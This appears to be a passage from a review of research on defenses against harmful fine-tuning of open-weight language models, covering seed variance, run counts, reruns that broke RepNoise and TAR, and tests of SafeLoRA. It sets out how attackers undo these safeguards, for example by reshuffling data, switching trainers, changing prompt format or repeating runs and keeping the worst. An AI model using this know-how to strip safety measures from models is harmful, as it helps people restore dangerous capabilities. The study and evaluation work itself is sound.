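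Whatever the seed, the fine-tuned models were substantially more harmful than the original, and further passes either raised the rate of harmful answers or left it unchanged. Smaller effects depended more on the seed. The Llama models gave more harmful answers on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges for the two temperatures overlapped so much that a team that trained only one model could have found the opposite.

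Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini five times on Alpaca, at about 17 dollars a run. These models were on average safer than the original, though the results varied widely. They suspect that OpenAI applies safety measures during or after fine-tuning, so this result is weak evidence about fine-tuning itself.

The paper reports its spreads as ranges from the lowest to the highest result, which are hard to compare between studies because they get wider as runs are added. If results follow a bell curve, the average range is 1.7 standard deviations with three runs, 2.3 with five and 3.1 with ten. A standard deviation does not have this problem. The open models were also small, and the prompts were all in English. The team tested no defense, so the study shows how much a harmful-response rate can vary between runs, but not how much a safety-preservation gain can.

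### Seed effects in newer studies

Several studies from 2026 have found variation of a similar size. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three training recipes on Qwen3-8B. The rate of harmful answers differed by at most 2.3 points between seeds, but the rate of refusing harmless prompts differed by up to 8 points. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), which studies a defense against harmful fine-tuning, trained the default version of that defense twice. The harm score was 24 in one run and 32 in the other before the attack, but 20 in both after it. The refusal rate after the attack was 20% in one run and 40% in the other, but the test had only ten prompts, so this was a difference of two answers.

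Results can also vary between seeds in larger models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Of 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion parameters, only two showed the effect consistently across seeds.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared models with different seeds in pretraining, the first stage of training, as well as in safety training. They took billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 collections of text, with three seeds per collection, and gave each model the same safety training with two further seeds, which changed only the order of the examples. They then ran each of the 150 resulting models 20 times on each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful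 request in text meant to get around refusals. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the models complied, the individual pretraining run for 32%, and the safety-training seed for 19% (95% interval 11% to 37%).

The 32% figure also matters for defenses. A lab can fine-tune Llama again with a new seed, but it cannot repeat Meta's pretraining, so every result on Llama depends on one pretraining run. Only tests on other models can show whether that run was unusual.

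### Why more prompts do not help

Adding prompts reduces decoding noise because each answer is sampled independently. It doesn't reduce the noise from a training seed, which produces one set of weights that answers every prompt. If a run happens to weaken refusals in general, the model will be more harmful on the first 400 prompts and also on the next 4,000. A larger test measures that model more precisely but doesn't show what another run would produce. Wang (2025) makes the same distinction in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explaining that noise averages out over questions when it affects each one independently, which is true of sampling seeds but not of training seeds.

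This can be written as a sum. Suppose the chance of a harmful answer to prompt i from training run s is

μ + aᵢ + bₛ + cᵢₛ

where μ is the overall average, aᵢ is how much more often that prompt gets harmful answers than others do, bₛ is how much more harmful that run is than the average run, and cᵢₛ is anything peculiar to that run on that prompt. Let P, S and M be the variances of a, b and c, with M also including decoding noise and P the differences between prompts. Averaged over n prompts and T training runs, the measured rate R has the variance

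Var(R) = P/n + S/T + M/(nT)

More prompts shrink the first and third terms, but only more runs shrink the second. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, used this split to compare training methods for BERT, an older language model, and proved that the third term becomes negligible when both numbers are large. For a safety-preservation gain G, with T runs for each of the two versions and separate seeds for every run, the variance is approximately

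Var(G) = P_G/n + (S₀ + S₁)/T

Here P_G is the prompt variance of the difference, and S₀ and S₁ are the seed variances without and with the defense.

Ignoring either source of variation makes a result look more certain than it is. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, using 25 pretraining seeds for each and a test covering 60 occupations. The p-value was 0.13 when they accounted for variation between both seeds and occupations, 0.005 when they accounted only for seeds, and 0.053 when they accounted only for occupations. Most defense papers that report an interval account only for variation between prompts, while a paper that averages three runs and reports their spread accounts only for variation between seeds.

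### How many runs a comparison needs

Assume that the harmful-response rate has a standard deviation of 3 points between training runs, both with and without the defense. This is a plausible value given the studies above, but it is an assumption. With one run of each version, the seed part of the standard error of the gain is

√(3² + 3²) = 4.2 points

With five runs of each, it is

√((3² + 3²)/5) = 1.9 points

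A single pair of runs can therefore show a 6-point gain even when the defense does nothing. The chance of a difference of 6 points or more in either direction is about 16%, even with an unlimited number of prompts.

The next table adds the part of the error due to prompts, calculated for two rates near 10% with the prompts treated as unpaired. All figures are standard errors of the gain, in percentage points.

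| Training runs of each version | 440 prompts | 4,400 prompts | Unlimited prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Increasing the test from 440 prompts to 4,400 lowers the standard error of a single-run comparison from 4.7 to 4.3. Keeping the 440 prompts but training with five different seeds lowers it to 2.8.

The number of runs needed to detect a true difference of Δ follows the same logic as the number of prompts. If σ is the standard deviation between runs, a test at the 5% level with 80% power needs about

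T = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)²

runs of each version, ignoring the prompt part. With σ at 3 points, a 10-point gain takes two runs, a 5-point gain six, a 3-point gain 16 and a 2-point gain 36. In practice each figure should be about one higher, because researchers have to estimate σ from the same runs. A few runs are thus enough to show that a strong defense works, while ranking two good defenses that differ by 2 points is beyond most budgets.

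Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, ran into this problem outside safety research. While comparing ways to fine-tune a model to reason in Greek, they retrained one version with three seeds, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 questions. That 7.7-point spread was larger than every difference in data or training method they had been interpreting, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. They calculated that, for 90% power, they would need about 11 runs of each version to confirm their largest effect (6.3 points) and about 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points, but they didn't have the resources for either.

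Their three runs also give only a rough estimate of σ, 4.4 points with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7. With five runs and an estimate of 3 points, the interval would still be 1.8 to 8.6. One remedy is to pool estimates from several models and datasets, as long as the variation is similar in all of them.

*No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, trained five models on data containing 1.21% unsafe images and five on data with none, then measured each model with five generation seeds. The training seed explained 6% of the variance among the models trained with unsafe images and 55% among those trained without. For the models trained without unsafe images, the paper gives a 95% interval of 16.7% to 18.8% for the rate of unsafe outputs. That width corresponds to treating all 25 measurements as independent, but they come from only five trained models. Allowing for this widens the interval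 to roughly 15% to 20%. It still does not overlap with the other group's interval, which starts at 21.5%, so the paper's conclusion holds, though it might not have if the difference between the groups had been smaller.

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) argue that a sound comparison of two methods should go beyond seeds and also vary the data sample and the choice of settings, both of which markedly affect results. For defenses, Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model might be worth more than single runs of five models. The answer depends on whether the claim is about reproducibility across seeds or transfer across models.

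### One defense on three seeds

In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) tested a defense on several seeds, which the Canadian study did not do. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. The defense, SafeGrad, works during fine-tuning by adjusting each training step that conflicts with a set of the model's own refusals. They tested the model on 291 harmful prompts at temperature 0 and used Qwen3Guard, a moderation model, to judge the answers. The damage to safety was greatest in Korean, where Qwen3Guard flagged 5.2% of the original model's answers.

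| Seed | Without SafeGrad | With SafeGrad | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 19.2% | 10.7% | 8.6 points |
| 1 | 15.5% | 8.2% | 7.2 points |
| 2 | 18.9% | 9.6% | 9.3 points |

The gains are calculated from unrounded rates. The team knew the result for seed 42 before registering its predictions, so only the other two seeds are a proper test, and SafeGrad passed with both.

The gain varied less between seeds than the rates did. The rates had a standard deviation of 2.1 points without the defense and 1.3 with it. If the two had varied independently, the gain would have had a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, but it was only 1.1. This is probably because both versions saw the same examples in the same order for a given seed, so an unlucky seed hurt both. Sellam and colleagues call this a paired design. If the two versions have the same σ and a correlation of ρ, the seed part of the variance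 becomes 2σ²(1 − ρ)/T. For σ = 3 and ρ = 0.5, pairing lowers the standard error with one run of each from 4.2 to 3.0 points. Three pairs are too few to measure ρ well, and pairing may not reduce the variance much for a defense that changes training more drastically. But using the same seeds for both versions and subtracting within each pair requires no extra training runs.

The paper's 95% interval for the average gain is 5.5 to 11.3 points. Nikkumbh and colleagues state that it accounts for the choice of prompts but not for variation between seeds. An interval based only on the three gains, using the t-distribution to allow for the small number of runs, is about 5.7 to 11.0. Both intervals are well above zero. The gain's true size is less certain, because native Korean speakers who read a sample of answers from undefended models found a smaller rise in harmful answers than Qwen3Guard did,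 and nobody read the answers of the models trained with SafeGrad.

Averages and standard deviations also describe some defenses badly. The three Greek scores looked more like two normal runs and one failure than like even scatter. A defense can likewise work on most seeds and collapse on a few, as reruns of RepNoise and TAR have shown. A handful of runs may miss these failures. If a defense fails on one seed in five, five runs have a 33% chance of all succeeding, and it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Five successes out of five are still compatible with failure on up to 45% of seeds.

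## Two published defenses rerun with new seeds: RepNoise and TAR

RepNoise and TAR are alignment-stage defenses from 2024, meant for models whose weights anyone can download. Their developers claimed the protection would survive even deliberate fine-tuning on harmful data. In 2025 another team took the released models and code, repeated the fine-tuning with the data in a different order, and got results ranging from the published level of protection to almost none.

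### How RepNoise works

Refusal training seems to leave a model's harmful knowledge in place, which would explain why a little fine-tuning brings harmful answers back. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) tried to remove that knowledge with a method called RepNoise. Each layer of a language model turns text into lists of numbers, called representations, which later layers use to predict the next word. RepNoise trains the model until its representations of harmful answers resemble random noise, so that later fine-tuning has little to build on.

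The training minimizes a sum of three terms:

L = L_harmless + a·L_noise − b·L_harmful

L_harmless is the next-word error on harmless answers, and keeping it low keeps the model useful. L_noise is the distance, in every layer, between the representations of harmful answers and random draws from a bell curve. L_harmful is the next-word error on harmful answers, and its minus sign means that training increases it. The constants a and b set the strength of the last two terms. The team used 10,000 harmful questions, each paired with a harmful answer and a safe one. It applied the noise only to the answers, because the model must still understand a harmful question to refuse it.

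To test RepNoise, the team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful question-answer pairs at three learning rates, six settings in all. A classifier then scored the answers to 300 harmful questions from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Depending on the setting, the undefended model averaged between 0.47 and 0.74, and the RepNoise model between 0.08 and 0.13. RepNoise therefore lowered the average score by 0.39 to 0.63, and no other method in the comparison did well in all six settings.

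RepNoise also kept the scores of Llama-2-13B and four Qwen models at or below 0.12. However, the team searched for new defense settings for each model, which weakens the evidence that the defense transfers. The team also notes that very low scores often came from models whose output had become gibberish.

The attack code presented the data in a fixed order and generated answers at temperature zero, so the results were perfectly repeatable, but each was a single draw. An appendix shows what happened with other seeds, which apparently controlled the training of the defense:

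| Attack | No defense | Seed 42 | Seed 7 | Seed 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples, middle learning rate | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 examples, highest rate | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 examples, highest rate | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

In the last row, the defense worked with one seed out of three. The average gain there is 0.19, compared with 0.62 for seed 42 alone. (The appendix's text describes seed 17 as resisting this attack, which contradicts its own table.)

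Rosati and colleagues used seed 42 for their main results. They explain that they left out averages over seeds because the method was so sensitive to the seed, but that sensitivity is a reason to report them. They picked the seed arbitrarily, but they also used it while searching a grid of up to 630 combinations of the defense's other settings, so the chosen settings probably suit seed 42 better than most. Small changes to those settings greatly weakened the defense. Doubling its learning rate raised the score after the strongest attack from 0.12 to 0.74, and training it for two passes instead of one raised the score to 0.78.

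### How TAR works

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) designed the main version of Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) to suppress dangerous knowledge instead of preserving refusals. They measured that knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test that serves as a proxy for expertise useful in building weapons. Its biosecurity part has 1,273 questions with four options each, so guessing gives 25%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they defended, scores about 70%. TAR's gain is therefore lower test accuracy after fine-tuning rather than a lower harmful-response rate.

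The first stage of TAR scrambles the model's representations of text from the hazardous field, much as RepNoise does. This stage alone lowered accuracy to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks then restored it to 61.6% on average.

The second stage makes the model resistant by rehearsing attacks. It repeats these steps 750 times:

1. Fine-tune the current model for 64 steps on hazardous text, as an attacker would.
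2. Measure how uncertain the attacked model is about the next word in other hazardous text.
3. Change the weights from before the attack so that the same attack would leave the model more uncertain.
4. Train on ordinary text at the same time, to preserve general ability.

In symbols, TAR looks for weights θ that minimize

λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

where E is the average over simulated attacks, L_TR is low when the attacked model is uncertain, and L_retain is low when general ability is intact. Calculating exactly how a change in θ would affect the outcome of an attack means tracing it through all the attacker's steps, which is too expensive for a large model. TAR therefore treats the attack as a fixed shift of the weights, attack(θ) = θ + Δ. It works out which change would improve the attacked weights and applies that change to θ.

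The developers first tried to make the attacker's error as large as possible. The model learned to increase the error sharply during the first few steps, but the attack then recovered quickly. Maximizing uncertainty instead kept the error high throughout the simulated attack.

The first release, in August 2024, claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and reported tests against 28 attacks. The current version of the paper uses 26 attacks, mostly of 500 steps. After these attacks, the TAR model averages 35.2% on the biosecurity questions, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and at least 61% for every rival method. The developers had already adapted TAR to some of these attacks. When they added to the rehearsals one type of attack that had beaten earlier versions, the average fell from 44.9% to 35.2%, so TAR may be less resistant to unrehearsed attacks than the 35.2%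 average suggests.

A second version of TAR protects refusals. After fine-tuning on harmful conversations, it gave harmful answers to 63.9% of a set of jailbreak prompts, compared with 72.5% for the undefended model. This difference of just 8.6 points is the only safety-preservation gain in the strict sense that the paper reports.

### The same attacks in a different order

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) at Princeton and Google reran both defenses using the official code and checkpoints (saved weights). Xiangyu Qi had also led the 2023 study that fine-tuned Llama 2 on Alpaca and Dolly. Because the team did not retrain either defense, their seeds varied only the attacker's run, whereas the seeds in the RepNoise appendix seem to have varied the defender's.

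The RepNoise rerun used the same data, settings and classifier as the original, except that it randomly shuffled the fine-tuning data. It covered six settings, with five runs of each. The published scores were reproduced with shuffling off, and they fell within the range of the five shuffled runs. But at two of the three learning rates, the worst run produced a model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

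For TAR, they repeated three of the original attacks on the biosecurity model, again five times each. The original paper reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. These figures were also within the range of the new runs. But each attack had at least one run above 60%, which restores about three quarters of the accuracy that TAR had removed.

The original results were therefore genuine, but they came from the favorable part of a wide distribution. RepNoise's average must also be worse than published in the settings where it failed. If one run in five scores about 0.7, the average is 0.14 even if the other four score zero, which is above the highest published score of 0.13.

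Instability early in fine-tuning could plausibly explain TAR's variability. Qi and colleagues found that the first steps of fine-tuning a TAR model can produce very large updates, which damage the model before it relearns anything. They suspect that much of the protection comes from this instability. Whether a run is damaged this way could then depend on which examples come first.

The TAR code was meant to shuffle the data, but a software library overrode the seeds that users set. Tamirisa and colleagues later confirmed that, as a result, their test attacks had presented the data only in orders already used in the simulated attacks during TAR's training. Repeating those tests could not have revealed the problem, because every repetition used one of those orders.

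In the RepNoise evaluation, 75.3% of the test questions also appeared in the data used to train and attack the model. The Princeton and Google team built a new test with 699 questions that appeared in neither the training data nor the attack data. When the team fine-tuned the models with its own training code, the model with RepNoise was about as harmful on this test as the one without it.

### A different trainer and a different prompt format

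The team also repeated the attacks with a standard training program instead of the defenses' original code. RepNoise then offered no visible protection, but the new set-up also sampled answers differently and corrected an error in how the old code calculated the training loss, so the change of program may not fully explain the result. The attacks on TAR became more consistent and generally more successful. Modest changes to those attacks, within the kind of fine-tuning that TAR was supposed to withstand, had a similar effect.

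The standard trainer result is stronger evidence against RepNoise than the shuffling experiment, which showed only that some runs break the defense. Ordinary runs with the standard trainer broke it, and an attacker can choose the software as well as the seed.

Before anyone fine-tuned it, the first TAR checkpoint still had much of the biosecurity knowledge it appeared to have lost in the original test. Its accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions was close to chance in the usual prompt format, but rose above 45% when the team put the same questions in the model's chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the answers from the full replies.

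### The replies and the second TAR checkpoint

Tamirisa and colleagues traced the prompt-format weakness to contaminated data. The text they had used to preserve the model's ordinary abilities contained much material from the field they were trying to suppress. They removed this material, retrained TAR with the same settings and released a second checkpoint. Changing the prompt format no longer raised accuracy on this checkpoint. The five-run experiment above used the second checkpoint, so the contamination cannot explain its failures.

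They also accepted the finding about seeds. After fixing the shuffling, they ran one attack five times and found that TAR held for about 500 steps in every run, after which the runs diverged. The paper now claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" instead of thousands, and its results are averages over three seeds. The rerun used 1,000 steps, so it does not contradict this narrower claim. A limited claim can still be useful, and Qi and colleagues compare it with the rating of safes, some of which are certified to withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

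Averages can still hide failures. In the original TAR paper, two of the 28 attacks largely defeated the defense. For example, if 24 attacks leave accuracy at 30% and two raise it to 65%, the average of all 26 is only 32.7%, which looks like success even though an attacker would use one of the two that work.

The second checkpoint also had serious side effects. The re-evaluation compared it with the original Llama model on several common tests:

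| Test | Original model | First TAR checkpoint | Second TAR checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School math problems (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming tasks (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful answers on SORRY-Bench | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| Harmful answers on HEx-PHI | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

TAR's developers had reported a loss of about ten points on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. These questions only require the model to rank four letters, so the scores may not reflect a collapse in its ability to write. On the math problems, the TAR models often produced strings of unrelated word fragments. The second checkpoint also did this on harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?", and its answers were much less fluent than the first checkpoint's by one measure. Low accuracy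 on WMDP may therefore partly reflect a damaged model.

Before any attack, the checkpoints in the last two rows already answered more harmful requests than the original model, probably because training on hazardous knowledge had eroded the earlier safety training. This version of TAR did not aim to preserve refusals, but the loss still matters to anyone releasing such a model.

Rosati, RepNoise's lead author, has since come to a similar view. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) cite the re-evaluation and write that existing methods of this kind "fail under systematic evaluation". They tested RepNoise on WMDP's biosecurity questions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After fine-tuning, accuracy was above 60% at four of five learning rates, with a spread of at most 2.3 points, so the typical run defeated the defense. TAR did no better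 at those rates. They also prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo a broad class of such defenses, including their own new one, with effort that grows only in proportion to model size.

### Why the worst run counts against an attacker

The re-evaluation judges both defenses by their worst runs because both claimed to stop deliberate attackers. An attacker can fine-tune a model several times, test the results and keep the most harmful one. If a share q of runs breaks the defense, the chance that at least one of k runs does so is

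1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

and the first success takes 1/q runs on average.

Suppose a defended model scores 0.12 in four fifths of runs and 0.72 in the rest, while the undefended model always scores 0.72. These numbers are invented but resemble the RepNoise results.

| Attacker's runs | Chance that at least one breaks the defense | Expected worst score | Gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
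| 5 | 67% | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 89% | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 99% | 0.71 | 0.01 |

The same defense has a gain of 0.48 against an attacker who tries once and almost none against one who tries 20 times. The expected worst score never falls as the number of runs grows, so a "worst run" means little unless the paper also gives the number of runs. On average, the worst of k runs is worse than a share k/(k + 1) of all possible runs, which puts the worst of five at about the 83rd percentile and the worst of 20 at about the 95th. A defense tested with 20 runs will therefore tend to look worse than an equally good one tested with five.

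One successful run refutes the claim that an attack cannot remove a safeguard, so five runs per setting were enough for the team's purpose. But five runs give only a rough estimate of how much work the defense adds for an attacker. If exactly one of five succeeds, the 95% interval for q, the chance that a run succeeds, is 0.5% to 72%. An attacker would need 200 runs on average at the lower end and fewer than two at the upper end. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a defense may make attacks more work without giving any worst-case guarantee, and they leave that question open. The results with the standard trainer suggest that RepNoise adds little work.

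### Why accidents need a different test

A developer may only want to keep ordinary users from weakening a model by accident. These users usually train once or a few times and choose the version that does their job best, rather than searching for the most harmful seed. The average result and the share of runs that go badly wrong therefore matter most. In the invented example, the average gain of 0.48 is large, but 200 of every 1,000 users would still end up with an unprotected model. A paper about accidental damage should therefore report a high percentile next to the average, and estimating the 95th percentile takes at least 20 runs.

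By this standard, the shuffling experiment counts less against RepNoise. If four of five runs matched a published score of 0.11 and only the fifth reached 0.72, the average gain would still be about 0.5. But these runs used harmful data, which someone who weakens a model by accident would rarely have. Harmless data are a better test, and RepNoise did poorly on them.

In the RepNoise paper's own experiment with Alpaca, the undefended Llama model's harmfulness rose from 1.02 to 1.68 on a five-point scale. The defended model's rose more, from 1.16 to 2.13, so the safety gain was negative. The paper still counts this as a successful defense because 2.13 is fairly low. The experiment used different defense settings from the main results and reports one score per model. On five harmless tasks that involved turning text into structured data, neither model became more harmful, so there was no increase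 for the defense to prevent.

The re-evaluation used 100 harmless Alpaca examples that an earlier method had selected as especially likely to weaken refusals. In five training runs on these examples, the RepNoise model largely resumed answering harmful questions. Most users wouldn't train on such a selection by chance, so the experiment probably overstates the average risk. But it does show that the model still contained the harmful knowledge, since the new data had none.

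The evidence is mixed on whether harmless fine-tuning can accidentally remove TAR's protection. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biosecurity model on economics texts, which improved its accuracy on economics questions by 5 points and raised its accuracy on questions testing hazardous knowledge only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The Princeton and Google team instead used harmless biology text from the data TAR's developers had chosen as knowledge to preserve. With one training set-up, this restored most of the hazardous knowledge, so a user fine-tuning on biology data might remove TAR's protection without noticing.

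## SafeLoRA tested on Llama and Qwen models

Developers apply RepNoise and TAR before releasing a model. SafeLoRA (which its developers spell Safe LoRA) is a post-tuning defense that anyone can apply after fine-tuning a model with LoRA, without safety examples or more training. Three independent teams published tests of it in 2026. SafeLoRA lowered the harmful-response rate in most of these tests, by amounts ranging from almost nothing to more than 30 percentage points, but raised it in others.

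### How SafeLoRA works

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from the weights of two published models: a chat model and the base model from which the developer made it. The base model can only predict the next word, so the difference between the two contains the chat model's safety training. For each weight matrix that LoRA modified, the method has four steps:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's: V = W_aligned − W_unaligned.
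2. Build from V a second matrix, C, which picks out the part of an update that lies in V's directions.
3. Multiply the LoRA update, ΔW, by C and calculate how similar the result is to the original update.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise, keep ΔW.

The similarity is

s = ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ · ‖CΔW‖)

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In other words, s is the cosine of the angle between the two updates. A low value means that fine-tuning moved the weights in directions that the developer's own training used little, which Hsu and colleagues believe is the root cause of the lost safety.

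The textbook formula for a projection is C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. It took about two seconds per matrix, so the team replaced it with a shortcut that is about 250 times faster:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

If V is square and has full rank, the textbook formula reduces to the identity matrix and leaves every update unchanged. (It did improve safety in the team's own test, so either V lacked full rank there or rounding errors affected the result.) The shortcut is not a true projection, because it also rescales the update. It multiplies the part of the update along each of V's directions by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is the size of V in that direction. For a square matrix, these multipliers average to the typical size of an entry of V. Weights in such models are mostly well below 0.1, and chat training usually changes them by much less. The shortcut therefore removes most of an update, unless the update lies along the few directions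 in which V is largest.

This suggests that SafeLoRA nearly switches off fine-tuning in the matrices it selects. The developers' results are consistent with this. When they projected every matrix of a Llama 2 model trained on harmful examples, 3.03% of its answers were harmful, the same rate as the original model. It scored 6.34 on MT-Bench, a test of general chat quality, compared with 6.31 for the original.

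### The results from 2024

The developers used the prompts from the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues and counted an answer as harmful if it contained no stock refusal phrase.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Original model | LoRA | With SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 harmful examples | 3.0% | 95.8% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100 harmful examples | 7.3% | 94.8% | 6.4% |
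| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1,000 dialogue summaries, 100 harmful examples | 3.0% | 45.5% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | the same mixture | 6.4% | 20.6% | 10.3% |
| Gemma | the same mixture | 2.1% | 93.3% | 32.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 3.0% | 86.7% | 6.7% |

These gains of 10 to 93 points are much too large to be sampling error, although the tables have no error bars and give one result per cell. All three models improved, but Gemma remained much more harmful than it was originally.

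The evidence on harmless data comes almost entirely from Llama 2. When the models were trained on the summaries alone, SafeLoRA lowered Llama 2's rate from 9.7% to 3.9% and Llama 3's from 7.3% to 7.0%. The paper omits Llama 3's results on Alpaca because the rate rose by only about 3 points at a sensible learning rate, which left little damage for a defense to prevent.

Hsu and colleagues also adjusted the strength of the defense to the model and the share of harmful data. On Llama 2, they projected 7 of the 64 modified matrices when there was one harmful example for every ten summaries, 18 when the harmful share was 30%, 34 when it was 50%, and all 64 when the data were entirely harmful. The summary mixture required projecting about 35% of the matrices on Llama 3, compared with 11% on Llama 2. A company that fine-tunes models for customers would have to choose a setting without knowing the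 harmful share in advance.

### Four newer models

In June 2026, Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who work at the same Canadian research council as Fraser's team, tested SafeLoRA on the chat versions of two Llama models (3.2-1B and 3.1-8B) and two Qwen-3 models (4B and 8B). They used five harmless datasets: Alpaca, school math problems (GSM8K), 10,000 science questions with written reasoning (Science10k), multiple-choice science questions (ARC), and true-or-false questions about a passage (BoolQ). For every model and dataset, they tried four LoRA settings, combining a rank of 16 or 64 with updates to either two kinds of attention matrix or all linear layers. Each run lasted five passes over the data.

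They saved a checkpoint after every pass, which gave 20 for each model and dataset. For plain LoRA, they reported the checkpoint with the highest task accuracy, since a user would probably keep that one. For SafeLoRA, they reported both the checkpoint with the lowest harmful-response rate and the one with the highest accuracy. Llama Guard 3 judged the answers to all 1,840 harmful prompts.

The next table covers the two tasks with written-out answers. Each cell gives the harmful-response rate, with task accuracy in parentheses, both in percent. The last column compares the two most accurate checkpoints, with a 95% interval for sampling error calculated here as if the prompts were unpaired.

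| Task | Model | LoRA | SafeLoRA, safest | SafeLoRA, most accurate | Gain, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-1B | 11.2 (35.8) | 5.7 (31.1) | 7.2 (32.7) | 4.0 ± 1.9 |
| GSM8K | Llama-8B | 6.9 (68.5) | 2.5 (49.7) | 3.2 (67.8) | 3.8 ± 1.4 |
| GSM8K | Qwen-4B | 8.5 (72.8) | 6.6 (78.1) | 6.9 (79.1) | 1.5 ± 1.7 |
| GSM8K | Qwen-8B | 7.0 (76.8) | 5.1 (71.0) | 5.9 (81.6) | 1.2 ± 1.6 |
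| Science10k | Llama-1B | 10.8 (55.4) | 6.0 (46.3) | 8.3 (47.4) | 2.5 ± 1.9 |
| Science10k | Llama-8B | 3.6 (74.1) | 3.3 (67.7) | 6.7 (69.9) | −3.1 ± 1.4 |
| Science10k | Qwen-4B | 14.2 (75.3) | 8.3 (76.8) | 8.3 (76.8) | 5.8 ± 2.0 |
| Science10k | Qwen-8B | 5.7 (77.7) | 6.6 (67.8) | 9.7 (75.9) | −4.0 ± 1.7 |

On the Llama models, the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint was less harmful and less accurate than plain LoRA on all four tasks with a measurable accuracy. The loss of accuracy could be large. Math training had raised Llama-8B's accuracy from 45.9% to 68.5%, and the safest checkpoint kept only 3.8 points of that gain. The most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint gave fewer than half as many harmful answers as plain LoRA and lost almost no accuracy.

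Vishnubhotla and colleagues present the Llama and Qwen results as a contrast between the two model families. With GSM8K, both SafeLoRA checkpoints of Qwen-4B were safer and more accurate than plain LoRA. With Science10k, both checkpoints of Qwen-8B were more harmful and less accurate than plain LoRA.

The contrast depends partly on how the checkpoints were chosen. The SafeLoRA checkpoint was the one with the lowest of 20 harm rates, while the plain LoRA checkpoint was the most accurate one, so the comparison favors SafeLoRA on safety and plain LoRA on accuracy. When the most accurate checkpoint is used for both methods, Llama-8B on Science10k, like Qwen-8B, became more harmful and less accurate with SafeLoRA. On BoolQ, both 8-billion-parameter models also had higher harm rates with SafeLoRA (10.0% against 7.8% for Llama, and 8.2% against 7.1% for Qwen), while the rates of the two smaller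 models hardly changed. The harm results therefore follow model size at least as closely as model family. With only two models per family, either pattern could be a coincidence.

### Which differences exceed the noise

With 1,840 prompts, the sampling error is smaller here than in most papers, but it is still at least as large as the safety gain of the most accurate Qwen-4B checkpoint on GSM8K. The safest checkpoint's gain of 1.9 points is just outside its interval of ±1.7, but that checkpoint had the lowest of 20 rates, so part of its lead is probably luck. The improvement in accuracy is better supported, at 5 or 6 points on 1,319 test questions, where sampling error is about 3 points.

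SafeLoRA's bad result for Qwen-8B on Science10k combines two checkpoints, neither of which was clearly worse than plain LoRA in both safety and accuracy. The most accurate checkpoint had a clearly higher harmful-response rate (9.7% against 5.7%), but its 1.8-point loss in accuracy is within sampling error. The safest checkpoint was clearly less accurate, by 9.9 points, but its harmful-response rate was only 0.9 points higher, with an interval of ±1.6 points.

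All of these intervals leave out variation between training runs, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not mention repeating any run with another seed. The shaded bands in their plots show the standard deviation across the four LoRA settings. This helps show how much the settings matter, but not how much the results for one setting would vary if retrained.

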